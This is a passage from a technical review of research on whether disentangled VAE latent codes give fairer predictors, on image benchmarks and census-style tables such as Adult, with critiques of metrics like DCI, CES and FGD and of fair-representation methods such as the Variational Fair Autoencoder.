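Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 VAEs from an earlier benchmark, all trained without labels. The benchmark used six methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which like the β-VAE limits how much information the code can hold. Each method was trained on seven datasets, at six settings per dataset and with 50 random seeds per setting.

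In four of the datasets (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D), the factors completely determine each picture. The other three are versions of dSprites with noisy pixels, random colours, or random backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*.

The experiments then tested every possible pair of factors, with one factor as the target $y$ and the other as the sensitive attribute $a$. In Shapes3D, for example, a test might check whether predictions of an object's shape change with the colour of the wall. Wall colour then plays the same formal role as sex in a census. The tests used more than 90,000 predictors, all gradient-boosted trees. Each was trained on 10,000 labelled codes, and none received $a$.

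For each predictor, Locatello and colleagues computed an unfairness score:

$$\mathrm{unfairness}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat{y}),\,p(\hat{y}\,|\,a)\big)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of values the sensitive attribute can take, and TV is the total variation distance between the predictions for everyone and the predictions for one group. Suppose a predictor classifies pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. Half the pictures show large shapes and half show small ones, and the three shapes are equally common at each size. The predictor's only error is to mistake 60% of the small hearts for ellipses. It predicts "heart" for 33% of the large shapes and 13% of the small ones, a gap of 20 points. The unfairness score is only 10%, because it compares each group with the overall share of 23%. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the score is always half the demographic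 parity gap.

The published score for a code is the average over all pairs of factors, which can hide a bad score on one pair. dSprites has five factors and therefore 20 ordered pairs, so a code that scored 20% on one pair and zero on the rest would average 1%.

### Disentangled codes were usually fairer

On five of the seven datasets, the unfairness score reached 15–25% for the worst codes. For a yes-or-no prediction about two groups, that would be a parity gap of 30 to 50 points, even though the target was unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The counterexample with the register of qualifications had shown that this can happen in principle, and the experiment showed that it happens with ordinary VAEs and predictors.

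Codes trained on the same pictures also differed a lot, and the more disentangled ones tended to be fairer. Locatello and colleagues ranked the codes by unfairness and by six disentanglement scores: MIG, SAP, modularity, DCI, BetaVAE and FactorVAE. The BetaVAE score comes from a linear classifier that predicts from the codes which factor the experimenters held fixed. The FactorVAE score uses a simpler voting rule for the same task, based on how little each coordinate varies.

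Higher scores on five of the six disentanglement metrics were associated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The association was strongest for DCI, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP. Modularity was the exception, possibly because it ignores factors that the code leaves out, so a code can score well and still contain little information that a predictor can use.

### How much of this is just accuracy?

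Prediction errors are a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. If the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, a predictor that is always right has an unfairness score of zero, so any unfairness must come from mistakes. When the groups are equally common, the score can be at most twice the error rate. This is because the true labels have the same distribution in every group, and the distribution of predictions within a group can differ from it by no more than that group's error rate. A code with an average unfairness of 25% must therefore have produced predictors that were wrong at least 12.5% of the time.

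Locatello and colleagues did find that codes with more accurate predictors were fairer, and earlier work had found that more disentangled codes give more accurate predictors. They therefore compared codes of similar accuracy. For each code, they took the five with the closest accuracy, averaged their unfairness, and subtracted that average from the code's own:

$$\text{adjusted unfairness} = \text{unfairness} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{5 nearest in accuracy}}\text{unfairness}_i$$

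They adjusted the disentanglement scores in the same way to test whether, among codes that lead to about the same number of mistakes, the more disentangled ones spread those mistakes more evenly across groups.

After the adjustment, most of the correlations remained, but they were weaker and there were more exceptions. Modularity still showed no consistent link. The correlations disappeared for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and for MIG, DCI and SAP on SmallNORB. DCI had been the best of the six scores before the adjustment, and SmallNORB was the only one of the seven datasets where its correlation disappeared.

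It is unclear which of the two correlations better reflects the effect of disentanglement on fairness. If disentanglement makes predictors more accurate and thereby fairer, adjusting for accuracy removes a real benefit. But if some codes are both more disentangled and better for prediction because they hold more information about the image, the unadjusted correlation overstates the benefit of disentanglement.

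### Choosing a fairer model without group labels

These correlations alone are of little practical use, because computing a disentanglement score requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy could serve as a substitute. They drew a dataset, a random seed, a target and a sensitive factor, and trained a predictor on each VAE with that dataset and seed. The most accurate predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time, compared with about half by chance.

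They argued that this would work if disentanglement were the only common cause of accuracy and fairness, and conceded that it probably is not. The bound on the error rate provides another possible explanation that does not involve disentanglement, because a lower error rate limits how unfair a predictor can be. The 84.2% also measures only how often the more accurate predictor was fairer, not how much fairer it was.

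A follow-up by Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, also removed the need for target labels. They trained VAEs on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. The pairs had no labels showing which factors changed, or how many.

The main method, Ada-GVAE, encodes both pictures and uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two posteriors are on each coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances. With distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 3.9, for example, the threshold is 2.0, so the method treats the first three coordinates as shared and the fourth as changed. It then replaces the two posteriors on each shared coordinate with their average and trains on the usual β-VAE objective for both pictures.

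Because of the averaging, a shared coordinate has the same value for both pictures, so the remaining coordinates must encode any difference between them. This avoids the rotation problem, because a change in one factor moves two coordinates in a code rotated by 45 degrees but only one in a separated code. Locatello, Poole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that matches the distribution of such pairs must be disentangled.

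"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" compares 6,000 VAEs trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained without pairs, across five datasets. Among the Ada-GVAE models, low reconstruction loss correlated with low unfairness about as strongly as a high disentanglement score did. Computing this loss doesn't require knowing any of the factors. When each pair differed in only one factor, the Ada-GVAE models selected by this loss were fairer than the unsupervised models selected by accuracy.

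This is the best result in the image literature for someone without group labels, but it requires paired examples. Adult lists each person once, so it has no two rows for the same person that differ only in sex. A survey that follows the same people for years would supply pairs, but sex would almost never differ within a pair, and the proof requires every factor to differ in some pairs.

### What happens when the factors are correlated

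All of these experiments sampled the factors independently. Träuble and colleagues kept the pictures and broke the independence. They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them with the same six unsupervised methods, on data in which two factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ tend to rise together. The further apart the two values lie, the less often such a picture appears in the training data:

$$P(\text{pair of values}) \propto e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad d = c_1 - \alpha c_2$$

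The constant $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The other factors stayed independent.

To measure how badly a code mixes two factors, Träuble and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict each factor and recorded how important each coordinate was. They drew a link between a factor and a coordinate whenever the importance exceeded a threshold. The entanglement score of a pair is the highest threshold at which the links still connect the two factors. These are the averages over 180 VAEs per setting:

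| Dataset | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, two coordinates each mixed size with angle. One followed the main trend, from small objects at low angles to large objects at high angles, and the other ran across it, much like the rotated code in the earlier example.

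Unfairness between the two correlated factors rose with the strength of their correlation. This fits the idea that entangled codes cause unfair predictions, but correlated test pictures could produce the same pattern. On such pictures, even a perfect predictor would have a parity gap that grew with the correlation, whatever the code looked like. The test pictures were probably uncorrelated, because some of the models trained on pairs reached an unfairness of zero, which an accurate predictor could not do on correlated pictures. Träuble and colleagues also describe the score in two ways, once as a parity measure on predictions and once as based on mutual information between codes and factors.

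I find their result on the disentanglement scores more worrying for anyone who works with tables.

The usual scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores on just the two correlated factors, only DCI clearly showed that the code mixed them. A code can therefore have a good overall score and still mix the two factors that matter for fairness.

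Träuble and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first used 100 pictures labelled for both factors to fit a linear regression that replaces the two mixed coordinates, which cut the entanglement on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. It works less well for factors with no natural order, such as colour, and race and occupation have no natural order either. The second repair, training on pairs of pictures, worked better and often gave a perfect DCI score despite the correlation. But they note that in fairness applications it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race to produce such pairs.

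*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no code can put correlated factors into independent parts, even when every factor is labelled, and that forcing independence lowers performance. The paper recommends conditional independence instead. Creager and colleagues also used correlated images, in a test called DSpritesUnfair, but they trained their VAE with group labels.

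A newer method avoids the independence penalty. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D without correlation and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs. The drop is small, but the score covers all factors, so it could miss mixing within the correlated pairs. The experiment did not measure fairness.

### Does the correlation hold for other models?

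Locatello and colleagues warned that other methods and settings might give a different relationship between disentanglement and fairness. Their VAEs differ in type of penalty, penalty strength and random seed, and a stronger penalty can change both how much information a code holds and how that information is arranged. An analyst therefore cannot use a correlation across these VAEs to predict how raising the penalty will affect a particular one.

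Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024) partially replicated the 2019 study in *α-TCVAE*. They trained six kinds of VAE, including a new one of their own, with five random seeds each, and again found that unfairness fell as DCI rose. Several of the methods and datasets were the same as in 2019, so they repeated the earlier work fairly closely rather than testing the finding in a new setting.

CelebA, the only dataset of people that Meo and colleagues used, contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. No model disentangled the attributes. Every model scored zero on a metric that checks whether single coordinates can identify a factor, and Meo and colleagues call the DCI and unfairness results on these photographs unrealistic. The evidence for a link between disentanglement and fairness is therefore missing for the images that most resemble census data.

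Such correlations can be fragile. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found a significant correlation between disentanglement and recommendation quality when the analysis accounted for differences between models, but not when it accounted for differences between datasets.

### What a census table changes

Because the factors in the image experiments are independent, pictures with red walls differ systematically from pictures with blue walls only in wall color, so wall color causes any shift in predictions between them. The cause is harder to isolate in Adult, where men and women also differ in occupation, hours worked and marital status, and a gap between their predictions has many possible sources.

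The most important condition in the image experiments is that $y$ and $a$ are independent, so a more accurate predictor tends to have a smaller gap. This no longer holds in Adult, where income and sex are related. In the earlier example of 200 men and 100 women, the most accurate rule had a gap of 31 points, while the other had a gap of only 14. Choosing the most accurate predictor worked 84.2% of the time on images, but here it would have meant choosing the less fair rule.

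Correlation among the factors also makes a model less likely to separate them, as the Shapes3D results show. Träuble and colleagues introduced one correlated pair at a time, whereas a census has many at once. A census also lacks some combinations almost by definition, such as a woman listed as a "Husband".

Without known factors, an analyst also cannot compute DCI, the score that best predicted fairness in 2019, and computing it from the table's columns instead could mislead. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual scores on artificial codes whose quality was known in advance. When one factor was a function of another, even a perfect code received a reduced DCI score. Adult's two education columns are related in this way. DCI also overrated a code that mixed its factors, with the score rising from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates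 grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

The VAEs in these experiments were designed for images. An encoder design that separates size from position in a drawing will not necessarily separate sex from occupation in a row of about 100 mostly binary columns.

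## Comparisons of VAEs trained on tables without group labels

Roy and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart on tables to the 2019 image experiment. They trained VAEs without group labels, scored the codes, fitted a predictor to each code and correlated the scores with the demographic parity gap. Little other work exists. In *A Systematic Framework for Tabular Data Disentanglement*, Tjuawinata, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have explored disentanglement less on tables than on images, text or audio. They argue that methods from those fields do worse on tables because the columns are related in more complicated ways.

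Roy and colleagues compared a plain VAE with a β-VAE, a β-TCVAE, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-II. They used five datasets: Adult, Credit Default (credit card clients), Bank Marketing (people a bank phoned to sell a product), Wine Quality, and the dSprites images. They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 75 runs, all with ten-dimensional latent codes.

The downstream predictor was a logistic regression, which limits what the study can show about the arrangement of a code. Rotating a code doesn't change a linear predictor's output unless a penalty favours sparse weights. Differences in the demographic parity gap must therefore come from the information in the codes, or from changes more complicated than a rotation.

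### What the three scores measure

Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much the decoder's output changes when one coordinate moves across its usual range. For the clerk in the first row of Adult, the calculation starts from his code of ten means and the row that the decoder rebuilds from it. It then moves one coordinate to 51 evenly spaced values, from three standard deviations below its mean to three above, and holds the other nine still. The score is the average absolute change in the output, taken over all columns, all 51 values and all rows:

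$$\mathrm{CES}(j) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{51}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|D(\mu + t\,s_j e_j) - D(\mu)\big\|_1\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $n$ is the number of columns, $t$ runs from −3 to 3, and $e_j$ is the unit vector for coordinate $j$. The step size $s_j$ is the larger of two values: the spread of the coordinate's means over the table and the typical width of the encoder's distributions. Suppose a coordinate with $s_j = 1$ shifts 10 of 100 columns by 0.5 per unit. The average absolute value of $t$ is about 1.5, so the CES is about 0.08, roughly the average for the plain VAE on Adult.

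An earlier version of CES moved every coordinate from −3 to 3 regardless of its usual range. If a coordinate normally varies by only 0.1, that sweep gives the decoder values that did not occur in training. The sweep also overstates the coordinate's effect tenfold if the decoder is linear.

Specificity is meant to measure whether a coordinate affects a few columns or many. The 2026 paper gives no formula for it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, had defined it for images as

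$$S(j) = \frac{1}{H(p_j)+\varepsilon}$$

where $p_j$ gives the share of the total squared change that falls on each output, $H$ is the entropy and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A coordinate that changes four columns equally scores 0.72, and one that changes 100 columns equally scores 0.22. No coordinate can score lower than 0.22 on a table with 100 columns, or lower than 0.42 on the 11 columns of Wine Quality. But the average specificities in the 2026 paper lie between 0.038 and 0.053 on tables. Measuring entropy in bits would lower the minimum only to 0.15 and 0.29. The 2026 study must therefore have used some other formula, which makes its specificity results hard to interpret.

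Feature-group disentanglement (FGD) is the study's substitute for DCI. The "feature groups" are groups of columns, not of people. For Adult they are demographics, education, employment and finances. Roy and colleagues add 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations to every column in one group and record how far each coordinate's mean moves. Dividing a coordinate's responses by their sum $w_j$ gives its shares $P_j$, and with $G$ column groups the score is

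$$\mathrm{FGD} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\Big(1 - \frac{H(P_j)}{\ln G}\Big)$$

On Adult, a coordinate that responds only to the employment columns scores 1, one that responds equally to employment and education scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all four groups scores 0. Roy and colleagues also report the same average without the weights $w_j$, which they call "Modularity". This is different from the Ridgeway and Mozer score of the same name.

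A high FGD doesn't mean that sex has its own coordinate. The demographics group puts sex together with attributes such as age, so a coordinate that mixes them can still score 1. The employment coordinate can also score 1 and still carry information about sex, because men and women tend to have different occupations. The test also raises the "Male" and "Female" columns together instead of switching a row from one to the other, so the row it produces doesn't describe a real person.

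Chance also accounts for much of the FGD score. When Roy and colleagues assigned columns to groups at random, the average was 0.097, compared with 0.138 for the meaningful groups.

### How strong are the correlations?

Roy and colleagues report the following correlations with the demographic parity gap. The intervals come from the standard Fisher formula, first with the 75 runs as independent observations and then with the 25 combinations of dataset and architecture.

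| Score | Correlation with the gap | 95% interval, 75 runs | 95% interval, 25 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.377 | 0.16 to 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.302 | 0.08 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.62 |
| Modularity | −0.063 | −0.29 to 0.17 | −0.45 to 0.34 |
| FGD | −0.096 | −0.32 to 0.13 | −0.47 to 0.31 |
| MIG | −0.053 | −0.28 to 0.18 | −0.44 to 0.35 |

The wider intervals are probably closer to the truth, because runs that differ only in their random seed are nearly identical. The three β-VAEs on Adult had the same reconstruction error to three decimals. With 25 observations, even the interval for CES includes zero. The study also tested 20 correlations, comparing each of the five scores with accuracy, AUC (a measure of how well a predictor ranks people), robustness and the gap. If all 75 runs were independent, the CES result would still be significant after a Holm correction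 for 20 tests, but the specificity result would not.

The three disentanglement scores show no clear link with the gap, but this is weak evidence that no link exists. With 75 independent runs, the data are compatible with an FGD correlation of −0.32, which would be a useful effect in the direction that the image experiments suggest. FGD was also noisy here, separating only one of the ten pairs of architectures after correction, and noise in a score pulls its correlations towards zero.

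A more basic problem is that the paper never defines the two demographic groups the gap compares, or which prediction counts as favourable. Wine Quality and dSprites contain no people, yet the reported sample of 75 includes their 30 runs. Roy and colleagues call the measure "an exploratory proxy" and propose to repeat the analysis on datasets with a protected attribute. They also publish no gaps for single models or architectures, so a correlation of 0.377 could describe differences of one percentage point or of twenty.

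Pooling the datasets adds to the problem, because a correlation across datasets can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each one. In the 2025 image study, CES and DCI had a correlation of 0.53 across all datasets, but −0.95 within dSprites and −0.98 within Shapes3D. CES was higher on Shapes3D because colour pictures change more than black-and-white ones, and the factors in Shapes3D were also easier to separate.

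Something similar could have happened with the gap. The plain VAE's CES was lowest on Adult, at 0.078, and highest on Wine Quality and dSprites, at about 0.17 on both. If the undefined groups in those two datasets produced large gaps, the datasets, which describe wines and drawn shapes, could alone account for a positive correlation. Roy and colleagues concede that their assumption of similar effects across datasets appears incorrect.

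### Two explanations for the CES result

If the correlation between CES and the gap is real, protected attributes may explain it. Roy and colleagues suggest that a high CES reflects a code that strongly encodes these attributes, which they say tend to be high-variance features. A predictor built on such a code would then treat the groups differently.

The premise is doubtful for Adult. A column of zeros and ones has a variance of at most 0.25, whereas the continuous columns have a variance of 1 after rescaling. Even if the binary columns were also rescaled, sex would vary no more than any other column. The argument works better for age, which is continuous.

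CES also detects information about sex poorly. A coordinate that records only sex would change two of about 100 columns. If half of the sweep flips the decoded sex, and each flip moves both columns by about two standard deviations, the coordinate's CES is only 0.02. A coordinate that shifts dozens of columns slightly would score much higher, even if it had nothing to do with sex.

A simpler explanation is that codes with a high CES hold more information of every kind, including about the group. CES and reconstruction error have a correlation of −0.886 over the 75 runs, so the codes that strongly affect the decoder are mostly those from which it can rebuild the row. Roy and colleagues accept the link but take it to mean that a heavy penalty lowers CES by worsening reconstruction. They note that on Credit Default, the plain VAE, the FactorVAE and the DIP-VAE-II had almost the same reconstruction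 error but CES values of 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183. This is a fair reason to treat CES as a separate measure, but it doesn't show that CES is related to the gap among codes with equal error.

The correlation between reconstruction error and the gap is missing. If reconstruction error fully accounts for the link between CES and the gap, that correlation should be 0.377 / −0.886, or about −0.43. If error affects the gap only through CES, it should be about −0.33. These values are too close to distinguish reliably with 75 runs, so testing the two explanations would require an experiment that varies CES while holding reconstruction error fixed.

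Neither explanation fits well with the finding that codes with a higher CES gave slightly less accurate predictors (a correlation of −0.282), since a code that holds more information about the row should normally help. Roy and colleagues suggest that such codes may capture variation in the columns that is irrelevant to the label. Differences between the datasets could also explain the negative correlation, since some labels are easier to predict than others.

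Specificity is easier to explain because it correlates positively with both accuracy (0.277) and AUC (0.460), and better predictors tend to have larger parity gaps where base rates differ, as in the earlier example of 200 men and 100 women.

### The β-VAE that learned almost nothing about Adult

The β-VAE shows how a code can score well on disentanglement because it holds so little. Roy and colleagues set β to 4 and got these results:

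| Dataset | Error, plain VAE | Error, β-VAE | CES, plain VAE | CES, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit Default | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine Quality | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| dSprites | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On Adult, changing any coordinate of the β-VAE's code left the decoded row practically unchanged. The error of 0.951 also suggests that the decoder barely used the code, because always guessing the column averages would give an error of about 1 if every column was rescaled to variance 1. The paper describes the binary columns as plain zeros and ones, but the published errors only make sense with this rescaling. Without it, guessing the averages would give an error of at most 0.14, because each of Adult's 14 original features adds at most 1 to the total variance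 of about 100 columns.

A β of 4 does this because a coordinate must improve the reconstruction term by more than four times its KL term. The clerk's coordinate, with a KL term of 1.83, would have to improve reconstruction by more than 7.3. A simplified VAE with linear networks, rescaled columns and a noise variance of 1 has an exact threshold, where a coordinate stays active only if the direction it captures has a variance above β. The two sex columns are mirror images of each other, so together they have a variance of 2. That is enough when β is 1 but not when it is 4, unless other columns such as "Husband" vary along with them. If every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.5, more than seven columns are needed to exceed a variance of 4. Images pass this threshold easily because one factor, such as the position of a shape, changes many pixels at once.

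*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* gives the same reason in general terms. Tables repeat less information across columns than images do across pixels, so a bottleneck that suits images may discard real signal from a table.

If the code is constant, a logistic regression makes the same prediction for everyone, so the demographic parity gap is zero but the predictor is useless. This probably happens with the β-VAE on Adult, though a low CES doesn't prove it. The encoder's means might still differ very slightly between men and women, and a predictor that rescales its inputs could use that difference.

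FGD can't register the loss. It works with shares, so dividing all of a code's responses by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. These are the averages over the four tables:

| VAE | Reconstruction error | CES | FGD | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.78 | 0.043 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.55 | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.080 |
| FactorVAE | 0.37 | 0.132 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| Plain VAE | 0.35 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.146 |
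| DIP-VAE-II | 0.27 | 0.167 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The β-VAE has the highest FGD and the lowest CES. DIP-VAE-II has the best reconstruction, the highest CES, and the lowest FGD and MIG. Across the five averages, FGD and reconstruction error have a correlation of 0.91. Five points are weak evidence, but they show how FGD can be confounded with reconstruction error. Someone who compared only the β-VAE with DIP-VAE-II might see that the β-VAE had a higher FGD and a smaller demographic parity gap, and credit disentanglement, when the gap was smaller because the β-VAE had discarded more of the information in each row.

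MIG doesn't follow this pattern, since the plain VAE scores best on it. The claim that more disentangled codes hold less information therefore applies only to disentanglement as measured by FGD and, in this study, to one setting per method. FGD is also reported only as an average over the tables, so the nearly empty Adult code may not have scored high itself. Roy and colleagues recommend trying β at 1.5, 2, 4 and 8 to find out whether the collapse is gradual or sudden.

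They had already varied β on dSprites in the 2025 study, with a single seed. As β rose from 1 to 16, DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (with a dip at β = 8) and CES, on its older scale, fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1. Raising FactorVAE's γ from 10 to 80 changed neither score. So on images too, the β-VAE's code had less effect on the decoder as disentanglement increased, but on Adult the effect practically vanished.

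*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) gives more direct evidence that the amount of information in the code matters. It reports an experiment on Adult with VAE-like encoders. Its multiplier, also called β, works in the opposite direction, so a larger value lets the code hold more information. As β rose from 1 to 50, both the accuracy of the downstream predictors and their demographic parity gap increased. The encoders were trained with group labels, so this isn't a test of ordinary VAEs, but the experiment varied one setting on one table, which avoids the pooling problem.

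### Can a table have a separated code that still holds the data?

Losing information isn't an unavoidable price of separation. The Unified Framework paper proposes a VAE called bfVAE, which minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL} - C\big| + \gamma\,\text{total correlation}$$

The β-VAE pushes the KL term towards zero, while bfVAE pushes it towards a target $C$ that grows from zero during training. This target sets how much information the code can hold, and the total correlation penalty affects how the code distributes that information across its dimensions.

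To compare codes without known factors, the paper builds a table $A$ with a row for each latent coordinate and a column for each data column. Each entry measures how strongly that coordinate and data column are associated. One method of computing the entries varies a coordinate and records the variance of each decoded column. The other runs a sparse regression of the coordinate's means on the original columns. Both methods average over repeated training runs after matching coordinates that play the same role, because their order can change between runs.

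The latent space separation index (LSSI) summarises the table in one number:

$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\big\|\,|A_k|-|A_j|\,\big\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\|A_k\|_1+\|A_j\|_1\big)}$$

The fraction measures how little the coordinates overlap. It equals 1 if one coordinate has associations (4, 0) with two columns and another has (0, 4), and 0.5 if the associations are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The factor $c_1$ is the share of data columns that have a strong association with some coordinate. The factor $c_2$ is computed only from the informative coordinates, those whose KL term is well above zero, and lowers the score if a few of them have nearly all the associations. For two informative coordinates with 90% and 10% of the associations, $c_2$ is 0.22.

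Unlike FGD, LSSI therefore penalises a code that covers few of the data columns or relies on one dominant coordinate. But it doesn't penalise idle coordinates. Like FGD, it also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the associations, so a code whose coordinates are all equally weak could still score well. It has to be read alongside the reconstruction error.

On a simulated table with 100 columns and six known factors, bfVAE had a disentanglement score of 0.913 and a reconstruction error of 0.39. FactorVAE scored 0.940, but its error was 1.28. The β-VAE scored only 0.252, with an error of 0.56. So bfVAE separated the factors nearly as well as FactorVAE and reconstructed the data much more accurately. This result is encouraging, but the data came from a factor analysis model and are much tidier than census data.

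Scores on real tables were lower and less consistent. On white wines, the regression method ranked bfVAE first, with a score of 0.736 against 0.466 for the β-VAE, but the method that moves coordinates ranked the β-VAE first. The coordinates still made chemical sense. One followed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, another followed chlorides, and a third combined density, alcohol, sugar and sulphur dioxide.

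The β-VAE in these tests also behaves quite differently from the one that collapsed on Adult. It reconstructed all five tables better than the plain VAE did, which would not normally happen with a β above 1. These tests probably used a β below 1, so "β-VAE" here may mean a weaker penalty than the plain VAE's.

None of the five tables has demographic groups. They describe simulated factors, wines, football matches and gene activity in tumours. The result most relevant to fairness is on CelebA photographs, where one bfVAE coordinate mainly changed a face's apparent sex, but the study trained no predictor, so it could not measure a parity gap. The same method applied to Adult would show which coordinates change the decoded "Female" column and by how much. That would be a better check than FGD, which does not measure sex separately.

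### Deciding in advance which columns belong together

*Structural Equation–VAE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relies on network design instead of a penalty. The model, SE-VAE, is inspired by questionnaires, where several questions measure one trait. The analyst sorts the columns into groups, and each group gets its own encoder and its own part of the code. The decoder reconstructs each group using only that group's part and a shared "nuisance" part, which absorbs variation common to many columns.

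They tested it on simulated tables with up to 50,000 rows and 4 to 12 independent traits, each measured by six columns. To make the task harder, they let some columns depend on more than one trait and added a disturbance that affected every column. Because they knew the traits, they could compute MIG, DCI and SAP. They also matched each coordinate to a trait and averaged the pairs' absolute correlations.

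SE-VAE beat the plain VAE and all the penalty-based methods at every sample size, with DCI scores above 0.75 on the larger tables. The penalties contributed little. The total correlation penalty raised DCI by 0.07 with 5,000 rows and by 0.01 with 50,000, and the KL penalty made practically no difference. The comparison favours SE-VAE because only it received the correct column groups, but the results suggest that knowledge about the columns helps more than a heavier penalty.

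An analyst could give sex, race and age their own part of the code in this way without using them as training labels. This might not isolate group information, because each encoder also receives a summary of the entire row, so the employment part could encode a person's sex. Even without the summary, occupation would be correlated with sex. Zhang and colleagues simulated their traits independently and did not measure fairness gaps, so their results don't show whether the method would isolate group information.

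### Other tests that measured a gap

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) come close to a direct comparison in *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*. They trained a FactorVAE and a plain VAE without group labels and measured the demographic parity gap of predictors built on each. One of their datasets, South German Credit, is a table of 1,000 loan applicants.

However, they changed the predictor's training to make it fairer. Their method, DVGE, first trains a classifier $d$ to predict the sensitive attribute from the code. While it trains the downstream predictor $g$, it shifts each code by a small amount:

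$$z' = z + \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta_1 \nabla_z d(z) - \eta_2 \nabla_z g(z)\big)$$

The first gradient shows which changes to the code affect the prediction of the sensitive attribute, and the second does the same for the label. The constants $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the strength of each, and the clipping limits the size of the shift. The aim is a predictor that relies less on group information, wherever that information is in the code. DVGE is designed to work without complete disentanglement, so it is a poor test of what disentanglement does by itself. If the FactorVAE and the plain VAE have similar gaps, the debiasing step may have removed the difference.

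The table is also small. With 200 test applicants, split evenly between two groups with a 70% approval rate, the measured gap has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so an effect of disentanglement would have to be large to stand out. Creager and colleagues also tested a FactorVAE on a table of crime rates in US communities, but as a baseline for the VAE they trained with group labels.

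## VAEs trained with group labels

The VAEs compared so far treated sex as one column among many. A VAE can also receive the sensitive attribute $a$ as a separate label during training. Some of these VAEs are trained to remove group information from the whole code. Others are trained to collect it in reserved coordinates, which the user deletes before fitting a predictor. Only the second design relies on disentanglement, so comparing the two helps show whether a small demographic parity gap requires it.

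### Removing group information from the whole code

In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) gave the decoder both the code and the sensitive attribute. The executive in the second row of the Adult dataset illustrates why this helps. The decoder needs his sex and marital status to reconstruct the value "Husband". It already receives his sex, so the code only has to record that he is married. Storing his sex in the code as well would raise the KL term without improving the reconstruction.

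This does not remove all group information. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) also trains its code to predict the label $y$, because otherwise the code might lose whatever predicts it. Where income is related to sex, a code that predicts income well also reveals something about sex. Louizos and colleagues therefore penalise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups' codes:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\,|\,a=0]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\,|\,a=1]\,\Big\|^2$$

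Here $\psi$ turns a code into a list of features, and the MMD compares the average list in each group. With $\psi(z)=z$, it would compare only the group means and miss the difference in the earlier coordinate, which had mean 0 in both groups but a larger spread among men. Louizos and colleagues instead approximate a Gaussian kernel, whose features capture the whole distribution. The kernel $e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$ gives an MMD of about 0.06 for that coordinate when the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the code has marginal invariance, which rules out a parity gap.

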